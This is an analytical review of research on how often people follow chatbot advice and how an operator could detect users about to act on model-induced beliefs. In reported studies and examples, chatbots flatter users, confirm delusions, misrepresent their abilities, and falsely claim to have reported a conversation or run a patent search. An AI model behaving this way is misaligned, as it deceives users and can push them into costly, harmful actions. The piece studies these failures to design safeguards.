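A large British trial suggests that people act on an assistant's advice quite often. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK, for the government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about that topic, and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight versions of the model's instructions, which varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included the participant's personal details. A ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about hobbies instead.

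Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people in the eight advice groups reported that they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, where people chatted about hobbies but also received advice, 59.5 percent reported the same. So a good part of the 75.6 percent may reflect a general readiness to try what a chatbot suggests, or at least to report having tried it.

Of the three variations, only including personal details in the model's instructions reliably affected whether people followed its advice. With those details, 77.7 percent followed it, compared with 73.6 percent without them. The best predictor of following the advice was the intention participants stated right after the chat. The overall sycophancy of the chatbot's replies did not predict whether people followed its advice, although a later exploratory analysis linked flattery in particular to higher rates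 of following it.

Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people follow advice only when little depends on it. They had a language model pick out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rate it on three scales: consequence, from reading something up to marriage or a large investment; reversibility; and the time needed to carry out the advice, from under five minutes to more than eight hours. They combined the ratings into a single score for stakes, in which time counted a little over half as much as each of the other two.

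People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60 percent of the time. The estimated rate fell as the stakes rose, but the decline was not reliable because the range of uncertainty just included zero. Very few cases were at the top of the scale, and the chart of the results leaves out seven people in the "very high" band because the groups were too small. People who talked about careers were less likely to follow the advice than those who talked about health (64.8 percent versus 73.0 percent).

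The stakes score also leaves out much of what makes an action costly. The rating instructions gave job changes as an example of a "moderately reversible" action regardless of who was changing jobs, so the office worker with savings and the one without would have received the same score. The time scale covered how long an action takes rather than how long the person has left to reconsider.

Following the advice had little lasting benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. People who followed the advice reported improving more than people who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, so those who followed advice may have been more motivated to begin with. An average user who waits a few weeks before acting on everyday advice probably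 loses little.

The trial has serious limits as a guide to costly offline actions. Its main result relies on self-reports, and "followed" could mean anything from sending one email to changing careers. It tested a single short conversation, whereas Micky Small's lasted weeks. The advice was also mostly sensible. A second model screened every reply and replaced harmful ones, but even without it, fewer than 1 percent of participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply. People who usually accept good advice might reject bad advice. The trial used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

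Repeated conversations probably raise the figure somewhat. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their reported willingness to take its advice rose slightly each day, whether or not the chatbot had information about them. Personalization at first made people less receptive, the opposite of what the British trial found, so its effect is still unclear. After the five days, participants who had used the plain chatbot or the one with a memory were less comfortable asking other people for advice. If that lasts, a user with a risky plan would be less likely to ask a friend about it.

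An experiment with real money suggests the opposite. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. The researchers would carry out any winner's decision. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, a second discussed it with another participant, and a third had no discussion. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the human advisers.

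Participants rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but those who had talked to it gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. However, the evidence that the advice had no effect is only weak to moderate, so the chatbot may have made people a little less generous.

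Maier and colleagues suggest that donations differed because the chatbot moved toward what the user wanted. It affirmed the user's choice in 87 percent of chats, while the human advisers did so in 47 percent. The sums suggested can hardly explain the difference, since when advisers named one, the chatbot's averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. When the researchers gave the model the same decision with no user to talk to, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries.

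This largely reconciles the two studies, because people can follow advice without changing what they do. Suppose a woman already plans to call her sister, a chatbot tells her that it is a good idea, and she calls. Luettgau and colleagues would count her as having followed the advice, while Maier and colleagues would find that she did what she was going to do anyway. Many users can therefore follow the advice of a chatbot that adapts to them, even if it changes hardly anyone's behavior.

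The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Maier and colleagues observed a choice rather than asking about it weeks later, their chats with the model lasted about four minutes on average, and splitting a possible windfall is a narrower matter than fixing a marriage. The average donation can also stay the same while individual donations diverge, if a chatbot encourages generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less. Two of the people who talked to ChatGPT cut their donation by more than £70.

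So the result is only mildly reassuring. An assistant that agrees with everyone would not, on average, cause more resignations among people who had never thought of resigning. The risk is to users already leaning towards resigning, and in the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirming replies made such people surer of themselves.

To measure how far advice moves people, regardless of what they already wanted, researchers have to assign it at random. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 employed adults in South Korea who had workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products, saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio produced by AI models, and could then revise their own. A bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed.

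After seeing the other portfolio, 81 percent of participants revised their choices, and nearly all of them moved toward it, by about half the difference. Across all participants, final choices closed 37 percent of the gap between the two portfolios. Adding a short explanation to the numbers made no detectable difference. The money was hypothetical and the models date from spring 2024, but unlike the 75.6 percent in the British trial, the 37 percent measures influence on people's choices.

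In ordinary life, people can also choose not to use the assistant. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment in health care, only 17 percent of patients who were offered a chatbot used it. Physicians prescribed less to patients with access, and the estimated effect for those who used the chatbot was about five times the average for everyone with access. This outcome was based on what physicians prescribed, not on patients' memories of whether they had followed advice. Patients with access also reported being less inclined to follow medical advice.

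### What Claude users did

Researchers can't ethically have a chatbot talk people into leaving their spouses or their jobs, so evidence about actions of that size has to come from ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models did the reading, in four steps:

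1. A small model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential harm. Reality distortion means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. Value judgment distortion means that the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, and action distortion that the user hands over personal decisions or messages.
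3. If a rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as an expression of regret or a report of something the user had done because of a false belief.
4. The model summarized what happened in these conversations, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could read descriptions of whole groups.

The ratings agreed fairly well with human ones, with more than 95 percent within one level. Anthropic illustrates the three kinds of harm with someone who is wondering whether to quit her job. Claude might give her a wrong idea of how well she would suit other roles, get her to put salary above the creative work she really cares about, or write a cover letter that she sends even though it doesn't express her motives.

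Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Sharma and colleagues also counted conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. They found reality distortion that had led to belief or action in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. For action distortion, it was 0.018 percent, or about 270 conversations, and they found no cases for value judgments. At 100 million conversations a day, the number they use to convey scale, 0.048 percent would be 48,000 a day.

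Some of the people who had taken on false beliefs relocated, ended relationships, filed documents or confronted supposed conspirators. Others took smaller steps, such as canceling subscriptions. They lost money and damaged relationships, and some put themselves at legal risk. Most expressed no regret and kept believing. People in the action distortion group had typically sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude wrote. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote "It wasn't me."

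User ratings show the same split. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic found that approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted decision or value judgment. Users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still rated the conversation favorably. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore probably miss cases like the woman who moved to another city to escape an imaginary conspiracy, even though it will hear from users like the man who sent his ex an embarrassing message.

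Sharma and colleagues point out that the two percentages are probably lower bounds, because they depend on users returning to the same conversation and mentioning what they did. Someone who resigns on Claude's advice and never mentions it isn't counted, nor is someone who reports it in a new chat, since the models analyzed each conversation separately. The first step also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe, and the third step excluded those rated mild.

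But these figures are lower bounds on harm of any size, not on costly offline actions. A user who wrote "you've opened my eyes" could count toward the 0.048 percent without having done anything, and an action that counts may be as minor as canceling a subscription. The two counts together come to at most about 990 conversations, and only some of those can have led to a costly step. It is unknown how many more people took such a step without mentioning it. The figures also count conversations rather than people, and one person in a spiral may account for several.

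Signs of actual harm varied widely by subject, appearing in around 0.6 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle or about society and culture, and in under about 0.1 percent of those about careers or business. Resignations and new companies may still be a concern, because careers and business are among the most common subjects people bring to Claude, and even a low rate could mean many people are harmed. The effects of a bad career decision also take longer to appear than those of a bad text message, and are less likely to show up in the same chat.

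### Costly plans that turn out well

A costly plan can still be a good one. The best evidence comes from *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016). In 2013, Levitt, an economist, set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a simulated coin. They chose a question, and heads meant making a change while tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt asked them to follow the result for two months and surveyed them two and six months after the toss. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job.

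Simply comparing people who quit with people who stayed would mislead, because the two groups differ in age, income and much else. The coin gets around this. People who get heads are on average just like people who get tails, so if they end up happier, the coin must be the reason. Levitt assumed that it could affect their happiness only by affecting what they did, which gives

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

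On important decisions, about 56 percent of people did what the coin indicated, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Heads therefore made a change about 12 percentage points more likely than tails did. If heads had left people 0.12 points happier on average, on a scale of 1 to 10, the formula would give a gain of one point for the people the coin had swayed.

Levitt found that people who made an important change were much happier six months later, and the gain was statistically significant separately for quitting a job and for ending a relationship. At two months, he could not distinguish the gain from zero. A survey a few weeks after the decision, like the one in the British trial, could easily miss such a benefit. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Levitt (2021) adds that people whose coin favored a change were more satisfied with their decisions.

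Most participants came through Levitt's own *Freakonomics* audience. They tended to be young, male and well educated, and fewer than half answered the six-month survey. More importantly, they were undecided enough to consult a coin, so Levitt's result applies to the user who has wanted to leave her job for a year and can't bring herself to do it. It has little bearing on a user who is certain that divine forces will pay her debts. For the undecided user, a cautious message from an assistant may discourage her from leaving, as a coin that comes up tails would, and on Levitt's evidence she would probably be less happy six months later than if she had left.

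People in his surveys also predicted their own follow-through badly. Among participants who were completely certain before the toss that they would make the change within two months, about 80 percent of those who got heads had done so, and fewer than half of those who got tails. By six months, participants overall had made slightly more changes than they had predicted for the first two months. People who announce a drastic step often take it later than they expect, so an assistant has more time than the announcement suggests.

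*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya. A random half got access through WhatsApp to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a business adviser, and the other half got a training guide. On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to revenue or profit.

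The average combined two opposite results. Access to the adviser lowered revenue and profit by nearly 10 percent among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, and seems to have raised them by about 15 percent among those who had been doing better. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the researchers' academic paper, states only that strong performers "may have benefited".

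Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different suggestions. According to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review, weaker owners tended to follow the generic suggestions to cut prices and buy advertising, which reduced their margins. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. A car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café rented out gaming accessories.

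So nobody could have predicted from the advice alone who would lose money by following it. "Lower your prices" is reasonable advice for a shop with large margins but may bankrupt one that barely breaks even. To avoid causing losses, an assistant has to ask about the business before it suggests anything, just as it would have to ask the office worker about her savings. GPT-4 was also far weaker than today's models, and a stronger model might give fewer generic suggestions. Newer trials could show whether the split persists. Anderson (2026) registered one with entrepreneurs in Kampala, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* covers 600 firms.

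OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) counted at least four million people in the United States who used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start or run a business. About 29 percent of them, more than a million people, had not started yet. Some of these prospective founders will start a firm because an assistant made it cheaper. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) estimates that areas with more AI gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas after ChatGPT appeared, and that small firms account for the whole increase.

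Cheaper help can also make founding a company less costly, in the sense of the five properties, by making the first stage cheaper. OpenAI suggests that more people may now be able to test an idea before committing much money to it. The man with the café could have an assistant draft a menu, a budget and a permit application for a weekend stall, and he could find out how many people walk down the street before he signs a lease there.

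## Detecting that a user is about to act

An assistant can usefully suggest a weekend stall only while the café lease is still unsigned. To do so in time, the assistant, or a separate program that reads its conversations, has to recognize that the user is about to take a costly step because of something the assistant told them. That requires four judgments:

- Weak support: the belief behind the plan has little evidence for it outside the conversation.
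- Model origin: the assistant introduced the belief, or agreed with it until the user was certain.
- Commitment: the user has moved from musing about the step to taking it.
- Near cost: the step is costly for this particular person, and it is close.

The detector should flag a user only when all four conditions hold. Without the weak support condition, it would flag everyone who acts on good advice; without model origin, the man whose brother talked him into the café; without commitment, people who are only daydreaming; and without near cost, people who cancel a subscription on a hunch.

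### Signs and look-alikes

Each judgment has typical signs in the text of a conversation, and each sign also turns up in harmless conversations.

| Judgment | Signs | Innocent look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak support | The user's only reasons come from the chat; a failed check gets an excuse | A novel in progress; religious faith; a founder's hopes for an untested product |
| Model origin | "You confirmed it"; a date, place or figure that first appears in the assistant's reply | "You said" before a fact that is correct; lines the user asked a character to speak |
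| Commitment | Bookings, deposits, a drafted resignation letter, news that the user has told a spouse or a landlord | A letter written to let off steam; a manager who needs a template; "I'm quitting tomorrow" after a bad day |
| Near cost | A sum close to the user's whole savings; a deadline; no other income | A refundable ticket; a new job already agreed; a hypothetical question |

A user's commitment is easy to overestimate. In Levitt's coin-toss study, many people who were certain they would make a change within two months did not. Paying a deposit or talking to a landlord is therefore better evidence of commitment than announcing a plan, because the user has already put in money or effort.

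Faith and ambition both involve believing more than the evidence shows, so a detector can't treat every unproven belief as a warning sign. It can instead look for specific claims that someone could check. Hannah Madden allegedly believed that divine forces would wipe out her debts, and her next bank statement would show whether they had. A man who resigns because he feels called to teach has made no such claim. A founder's belief that a supermarket has already agreed to stock her product can be checked today, while her hope that people will like it involves only ordinary uncertainty.

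Fiction is the hardest case to distinguish from a real plan because a single story can trigger all four judgments. A screenwriter might ask for a scene in which a woman empties her savings account and drives to the coast because a chatbot promised her a soulmate. Questions about real bus times or the writer's own bank would suggest that the writer plans to act, although some novelists check bus times to make a story accurate.

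Suppose a detector flags a conversation only when all four judgments are positive, and each judgment is right nine times in ten, both on real cases and on ordinary conversations. If the mistakes were independent, the detector would flag 66 percent of real cases (0.9⁴) and one in 10,000 ordinary conversations (0.1⁴). But when a conversation about a screenplay causes a mistake in one judgment, mistakes in the others become more likely, so the true rate of false alarms would be much higher.

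### Ten days with a bicycle trailer

An invented example shows how the judgments change over time. Helen keeps the books for a school, has $9,000 in savings, and has designed a folding bicycle trailer. She talks to an assistant about the trailer over ten days.

| Day | What happens | Weak support | Model origin | Commitment | Near cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helen describes the trailer. The assistant calls the design clever. | No | No | No | No |
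| 2 | She wonders whether anyone has patented it. The assistant replies that it has searched the patent records and found nothing similar. It has no search tool. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | She jokes that she will quit tomorrow and become a trailer tycoon. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Her brother has seen a trailer like it in a shop. The assistant replies that the hinge must be different, and she agrees. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
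| 7 | In a new chat, she writes that her design is unpatented and asks what a mold for the hinge would cost. | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| 8 | In the same chat, she writes that she has promised a workshop $9,000 for the mold. The payment is due on day 10 and is nonrefundable. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | In another new chat, she asks for a friendly letter giving two weeks' notice. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
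| 10 | She asks how to raise the daily limit on her bank transfers. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector that reads one message at a time works badly here. It is most likely to react on day 4, when Helen is joking. Her messages on days 9 and 10 are ordinary, though she is about to give up her salary and her savings. Her day 8 message reveals a large payment and a deadline, but it doesn't mention that the patent search never took place.

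Reading one chat at a time is better, but it still fails on day 7. The made-up patent search is in an earlier chat, so Helen appears to have arrived already convinced.

Researchers who study such cases increasingly test with long conversations. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) argues that because the harms emerge over extended dialogue, an evaluation has to examine how accumulated context affects a model. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a detector in which a language model rereads the whole preceding dialogue at every turn and scores the newest message several times. The detector looks for signs of one-sided emotional attachment to the chatbot, not for plans to act.

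Suppose instead that on day 6 Helen pays a patent attorney, who searches properly and finds nothing. Everything she types from day 7 onward could stay the same, but her belief now has good support, so the four judgments are no longer all true. If she never mentions the attorney, even a detector that reads every word will raise a false alarm. Sometimes the only way to find out whether a user has checked is to ask.

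The table also shows that the best day to speak was day 2 or, failing that, day 5. Two of the four judgments, weak support and model origin, already held on those days, and an assistant needs only those two to withdraw its own claim about the patent records. All four are needed only when the operator is considering something more intrusive than a correction.

### How well a model can label real conversations

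*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to label the signs of a spiral. It is by the same team whose donated chat logs provided the earlier evidence on how users and chatbots influence each other. The study covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, and the longest conversation ran to 5,067 messages.

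The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a user's delusional belief or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. There were too many messages (391,562) to code by hand, so they used a Gemini model. For each code, the model scored how well a message matched from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match. For codes about suicide and violence, and a few others, the researchers raised the cut-off to 9 to reduce false alarms, accepting that they would miss more real matches.

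They then checked 560 of the labels by hand, with three people rating each message. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9 percent of the time. Two raters who guess will also agree quite often, however, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often the model and the humans each answered "yes", they would have agreed on about 49 percent of messages by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The humans agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a similar measure. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the task, so a better model could not remove all of it.

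The errors were mostly false alarms. The model missed 8 of the 191 messages that humans judged to be matches and flagged 116 that they rejected, which gives a sensitivity of 96 percent and a precision of 61 percent. Half of the 560 messages were in the sample because the model had already flagged them. Among the other half, drawn at random, precision fell to 39 percent and sensitivity to 76 percent. These random messages still came from people during severe episodes. Real cases are far rarer among ordinary users, so an even larger share of the flags would be false.

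Two of the codes would matter in Helen's case. One covers chatbots that misrepresent their own abilities, as her assistant did when it claimed to have searched the patent records. Humans confirmed 5 of the 14 messages that the model flagged for this. The other covers replies that explain away contrary evidence, like the remark about her brother's trailer. The test sample contained no message that a majority of the human raters accepted as an example of this, so it can't be used to measure how well the model finds such replies.

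None of the 28 codes covers spending, travel or leaving a job. The study therefore gives some evidence about weak support and model origin, but almost none about commitment and near cost. Several users did take offline steps or prepare to take them. One decided to notify space agencies of a discovery, another tried to found a church, and a third began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. To catch such steps, an operator would have to write new codes.

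A code for detecting that a user is about to act would also have to drop the rule, found in each existing code, that the model should ignore text addressed to someone else, such as an email the user has pasted in. That rule is sensible when the aim is to find out what the user believes, since a letter may be a draft for another person. But a resignation letter is addressed to someone else, and it is one of the clearest signs of commitment.

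To avoid false matches, the code for delusional belief excludes fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology and the common religions. The researchers needed many rounds of revision before the model could distinguish role play from sincere statements reasonably well. But one participant started by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up convinced that it was a conscious version of a character. A fixed rule to ignore fiction would have excluded the beginning of that episode.

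Moore and colleagues warn against using their codes to decide whether a conversation is delusional. Many of the coded behaviors also occur in healthy conversations, and every log they studied came from someone who had been harmed, so they had no ordinary users for comparison. Because the tool produces false alarms, they recommend it only for broad statistics or as a first filter before a human reads the messages.

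### OpenAI's classifiers and the Brooks transcripts

OpenAI already had programs that could measure some of this. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint study with MIT, describes 25 classifiers, each using a language model to check for one emotional cue. Some check for loneliness or dependence in the user, and others for behavior by the assistant, such as using pet names. OpenAI published the classifiers for anyone to use.

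Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran the published classifiers on more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which had convinced him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. More than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

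These figures aren't yet enough for an alarm, because an operator would also need to know how often ordinary conversations score as high. Assistants often agree with people, and if half of all users who discuss a business idea received unwavering agreement, the classifier would flag half of them. The study that introduced the classifiers describes their results as general statistics about usage and cautions that they may misjudge individual conversations. The two figures for Brooks also measure only ChatGPT's behavior. High scores would support a judgment of model origin, but they would look much the same whether the user was about to wire his savings to a stranger or only enjoyed being called a genius.

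Even so, a signal that persists through most of a million words is much harder to dismiss than one bad label. Adler complains that no one acted on it. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation but the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is unclear whether the company was running them on live conversations at the time. OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

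When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it assured him that it had done so and that humans would review the case. But Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review nor see whether the conversation had been flagged automatically. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him. The classifiers, Brooks's request in the chat and his emails could each have alerted OpenAI, but none of them led to action during those exchanges.

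### Recognizing trouble without acting on it

A model can also recognize something and fail to act on it in the same reply. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Lost in Delusion* using 4,200 simulated conversations.

The researchers had a language model recombine features from 40 published cases of chatbot-reinforced delusions into 30 fictional people. Each had one of three kinds of delusion: that the AI was conscious, that a relationship with it could replace other needs, or that God had given them a mission. Another model then played these people in 16-turn conversations. The user's distress rose from none through mild to moderate, and in the last four turns the user also disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone.

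Each conversation had a matched control, in which the same person went through the same stages of distress without the delusion. If a model behaves well in the control and badly in the delusional version, the delusion is probably the reason. A separate model scored each reply for whether it confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm, and whether it directed the user to professional or personal support. Its scores agreed well with human annotators' scores.

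Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of turns. Among the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B in 53 to 61 percent. In the control conversations, all six chatbots stayed below 6 percent.

Some of the weaker models also directed users to support less often when the user was delusional. OLMo-3-7B did so in 8.3 percent of its replies during the last four turns, compared with 37.2 percent in the control conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in nearly every reply in both cases, and they began earlier when the user was delusional.

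The weaker models had detected the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues told the open-weight models to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 93.6 percent of the late turns in the controls and at least 88.1 percent of those with a delusion. A model may correctly detect that a user has stopped eating and then praise him for rising above his body. The researchers call this a recognition-intervention gap.

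The likely cause is the assistant's earlier agreement. The researchers counted how many turns in a row a chatbot had accepted the user's premises without challenge in a subset of the conversations. After four or more such turns, the chatbot directed delusional users to support in 24 percent of its replies, compared with 60 percent in the controls. Sympathy for the user's feelings also made help less likely, but by about the same amount in both kinds of conversation. This is a correlation within simulated chats, and the researchers present the mechanism as a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits evidence from real logs that a chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones more than anything else.

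### Eight ways to prompt the model

Aquilina and colleagues next tried to close the gap by changing what the four open-weight models did before each reply. They left out Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which had little room to improve. The table gives the results for the delusional conversations. Confirmation scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The last column covers only the final stage, when the user disclosed a risk of harm.

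| What the model does or receives before replying | Delusion confirmation | Replies that direct the user to support |
|---|---|---|
| A short instruction to be concise and natural (the baseline) | 0.88 | 36% |
| Assesses the user's distress | 0.83 | 38% |
| Assesses whether the user holds delusional beliefs | 0.66 | 39% |
| Writes a recommendation for how to reply | 0.88 | 34% |
| Assesses distress, then writes a recommendation | 0.75 | 43% |
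| Assesses delusion, then writes a recommendation | 0.60 | 45% |
| Summarizes the conversation | 0.94 | 28% |
| A fixed instruction to put safety first | 0.75 | 40% |

Asking about distress hardly helped. It made the models less likely to enable harm in the control conversations, but not when the user was delusional. Having the model check specifically for a delusion and then write down how to respond worked best. This was the only condition that clearly reduced confirmation of the delusion relative to its effect in the controls. The weaker models still remained far behind Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which, without any of this prompting, averaged 0.03 on confirmation and directed users to support in 98 percent of replies.

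One simulated user, a former teacher, believes that doctors are poisoning her mother and plans to remove her from a medical facility because "the ai confirmed what i already knew". All four judgments hold, and she states the model origin herself. Under the baseline prompt, Qwen3-30B told a nearly identical version of her that she was ready to take her mother home. When the model first had to assess her beliefs and write a recommendation, it urged her to talk to a mental health professional before taking any irreversible step.

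The remedy depends on how well a model can tell who is delusional, and that varied widely. Aquilina and colleagues measure it with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 score is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. OLMo-3-7B scored 0.33, Llama-3.1-8B 0.72, Llama-3.3-70B 0.86 and Qwen3-30B 0.87. Given 100 delusional turns and 100 ordinary ones, OLMo-3-7B would flag 20 delusional turns and 1 ordinary turn. Its precision is 95 percent (20 out of 21), but its sensitivity is only 20 percent, so its F1 is 0.33. Llama-3.1-8B would flag 91 delusional turns and 62 ordinary ones. Its precision is 59 percent and its sensitivity 91 percent, so its F1 is 0.72.

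A detector can have a respectable F1 of 0.72 and still raise a false alarm on most ordinary turns, because F1 doesn't count the ordinary turns it correctly leaves alone. F1 also depends on the mix of cases in the test. In real traffic, where delusional turns are rare, the same detector would have a much lower F1.

One of Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms involved the former teacher again, this time in a control conversation without a delusion. She wanted to try burning sage and using lavender oil in place of her mother's hospital medication, and felt the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit. The model diagnosed a spiritual delusion and began questioning her about it. Aquilina and colleagues consider this a family disagreement in which one side uses spiritual language. She needed to hear that stopping the medication could be dangerous, but an assistant can tell her so without deciding she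 is deluded.

Qwen3-30B was the best of the four models at spotting delusions but, under the baseline prompt, among the worst at responding to them, so better detection alone would not have fixed its responses. In these experiments, the model's assessment was only added as a note to the instructions for its next reply, and the model could disregard it. An operator could instead use the assessment to trigger something the conversational model does not control, such as a message written by a separate program. Brooks's case calls for the same change on a larger scale.

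The good results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 show that the gap is not inherent in language models. They are less reassuring about people like Helen, because the simulated users all became visibly distressed. In the last four turns, those users disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, which companies have worked hard to train their models to notice. By contrast, Micky Small was hopeful when she drove to the beach, and Helen is having one of the best weeks of her life. A 16-turn conversation is also short compared with real spirals. Researchers at Stanford replayed 589 real conversation histories from 18 harmed users to a range of models. Some delusion-linked behaviors were less common in larger and more recent models, but the rates remained high and newer models were not consistently better.

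### Carrying a warning from one chat to the next

Helen's chat on day 7 looked harmless because the evidence was in another chat. OpenAI has built a system for this problem, though for a different kind of danger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model trained for safety reasoning writes about earlier signs of risk. These notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

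A user might write about wanting to die in one chat and ask a seemingly innocent question about medicines in the next. With a note from the first chat, ChatGPT can treat the question as a possible sign of suicide risk and respond with more care.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult. Within a single long chat, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. When the risk was spread over several chats, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind these percentages, so readers can't tell how often the responses were still unsafe. If the percentages are relative gains, 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 safe responses in a hundred to 30, or from 60 to 90.

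The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters more than it would in an ordinary chat, because an error in a note carries over into later conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes, so the added caution seems to have done little harm to ordinary conversations.

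The result also contrasts with the experiments on open-weight models, where summarizing the conversation before replying made matters worse. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the models rehearsed the delusion while summarizing. OpenAI's notes come from a model trained to write them and contain only facts relevant to safety. A summary can avoid repeating the delusion by reporting it as a belief, as in "the user has stopped sleeping and believes she has a mission" rather than "the user is preparing for her sacred mission."

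The system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention money, careers or travel. Nothing in the published design would connect Helen's resignation letter to the patent search the assistant had made up a week earlier. The technique could probably be adapted to cases like hers, using a note such as "On day 2 the assistant stated, without searching, that no similar patent exists. The user has not mentioned any other check."

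### What the watching would cost in privacy

Extending such notes to ordinary life plans would require an operator to monitor many more people, because few users disclose suicidal thoughts in any given week but many discuss their savings, marriage or boss. Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* reports that Moore and colleagues propose detection filters for chatbots and acknowledge that privacy concerns could hinder their use.

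A detector adds a privacy risk even though the operator already has the conversations, because it condenses them into short statements about what a user is about to do. A statement that a user will resign on Friday and has $9,000 left is far easier to search for, leak or demand in a lawsuit than the hundreds of messages it came from. An employer or a spouse's divorce lawyer might be very interested in it. Some users would also stop confiding in the assistant if they knew it kept such records, and a woman secretly planning to leave a violent husband would have good reason to do so.

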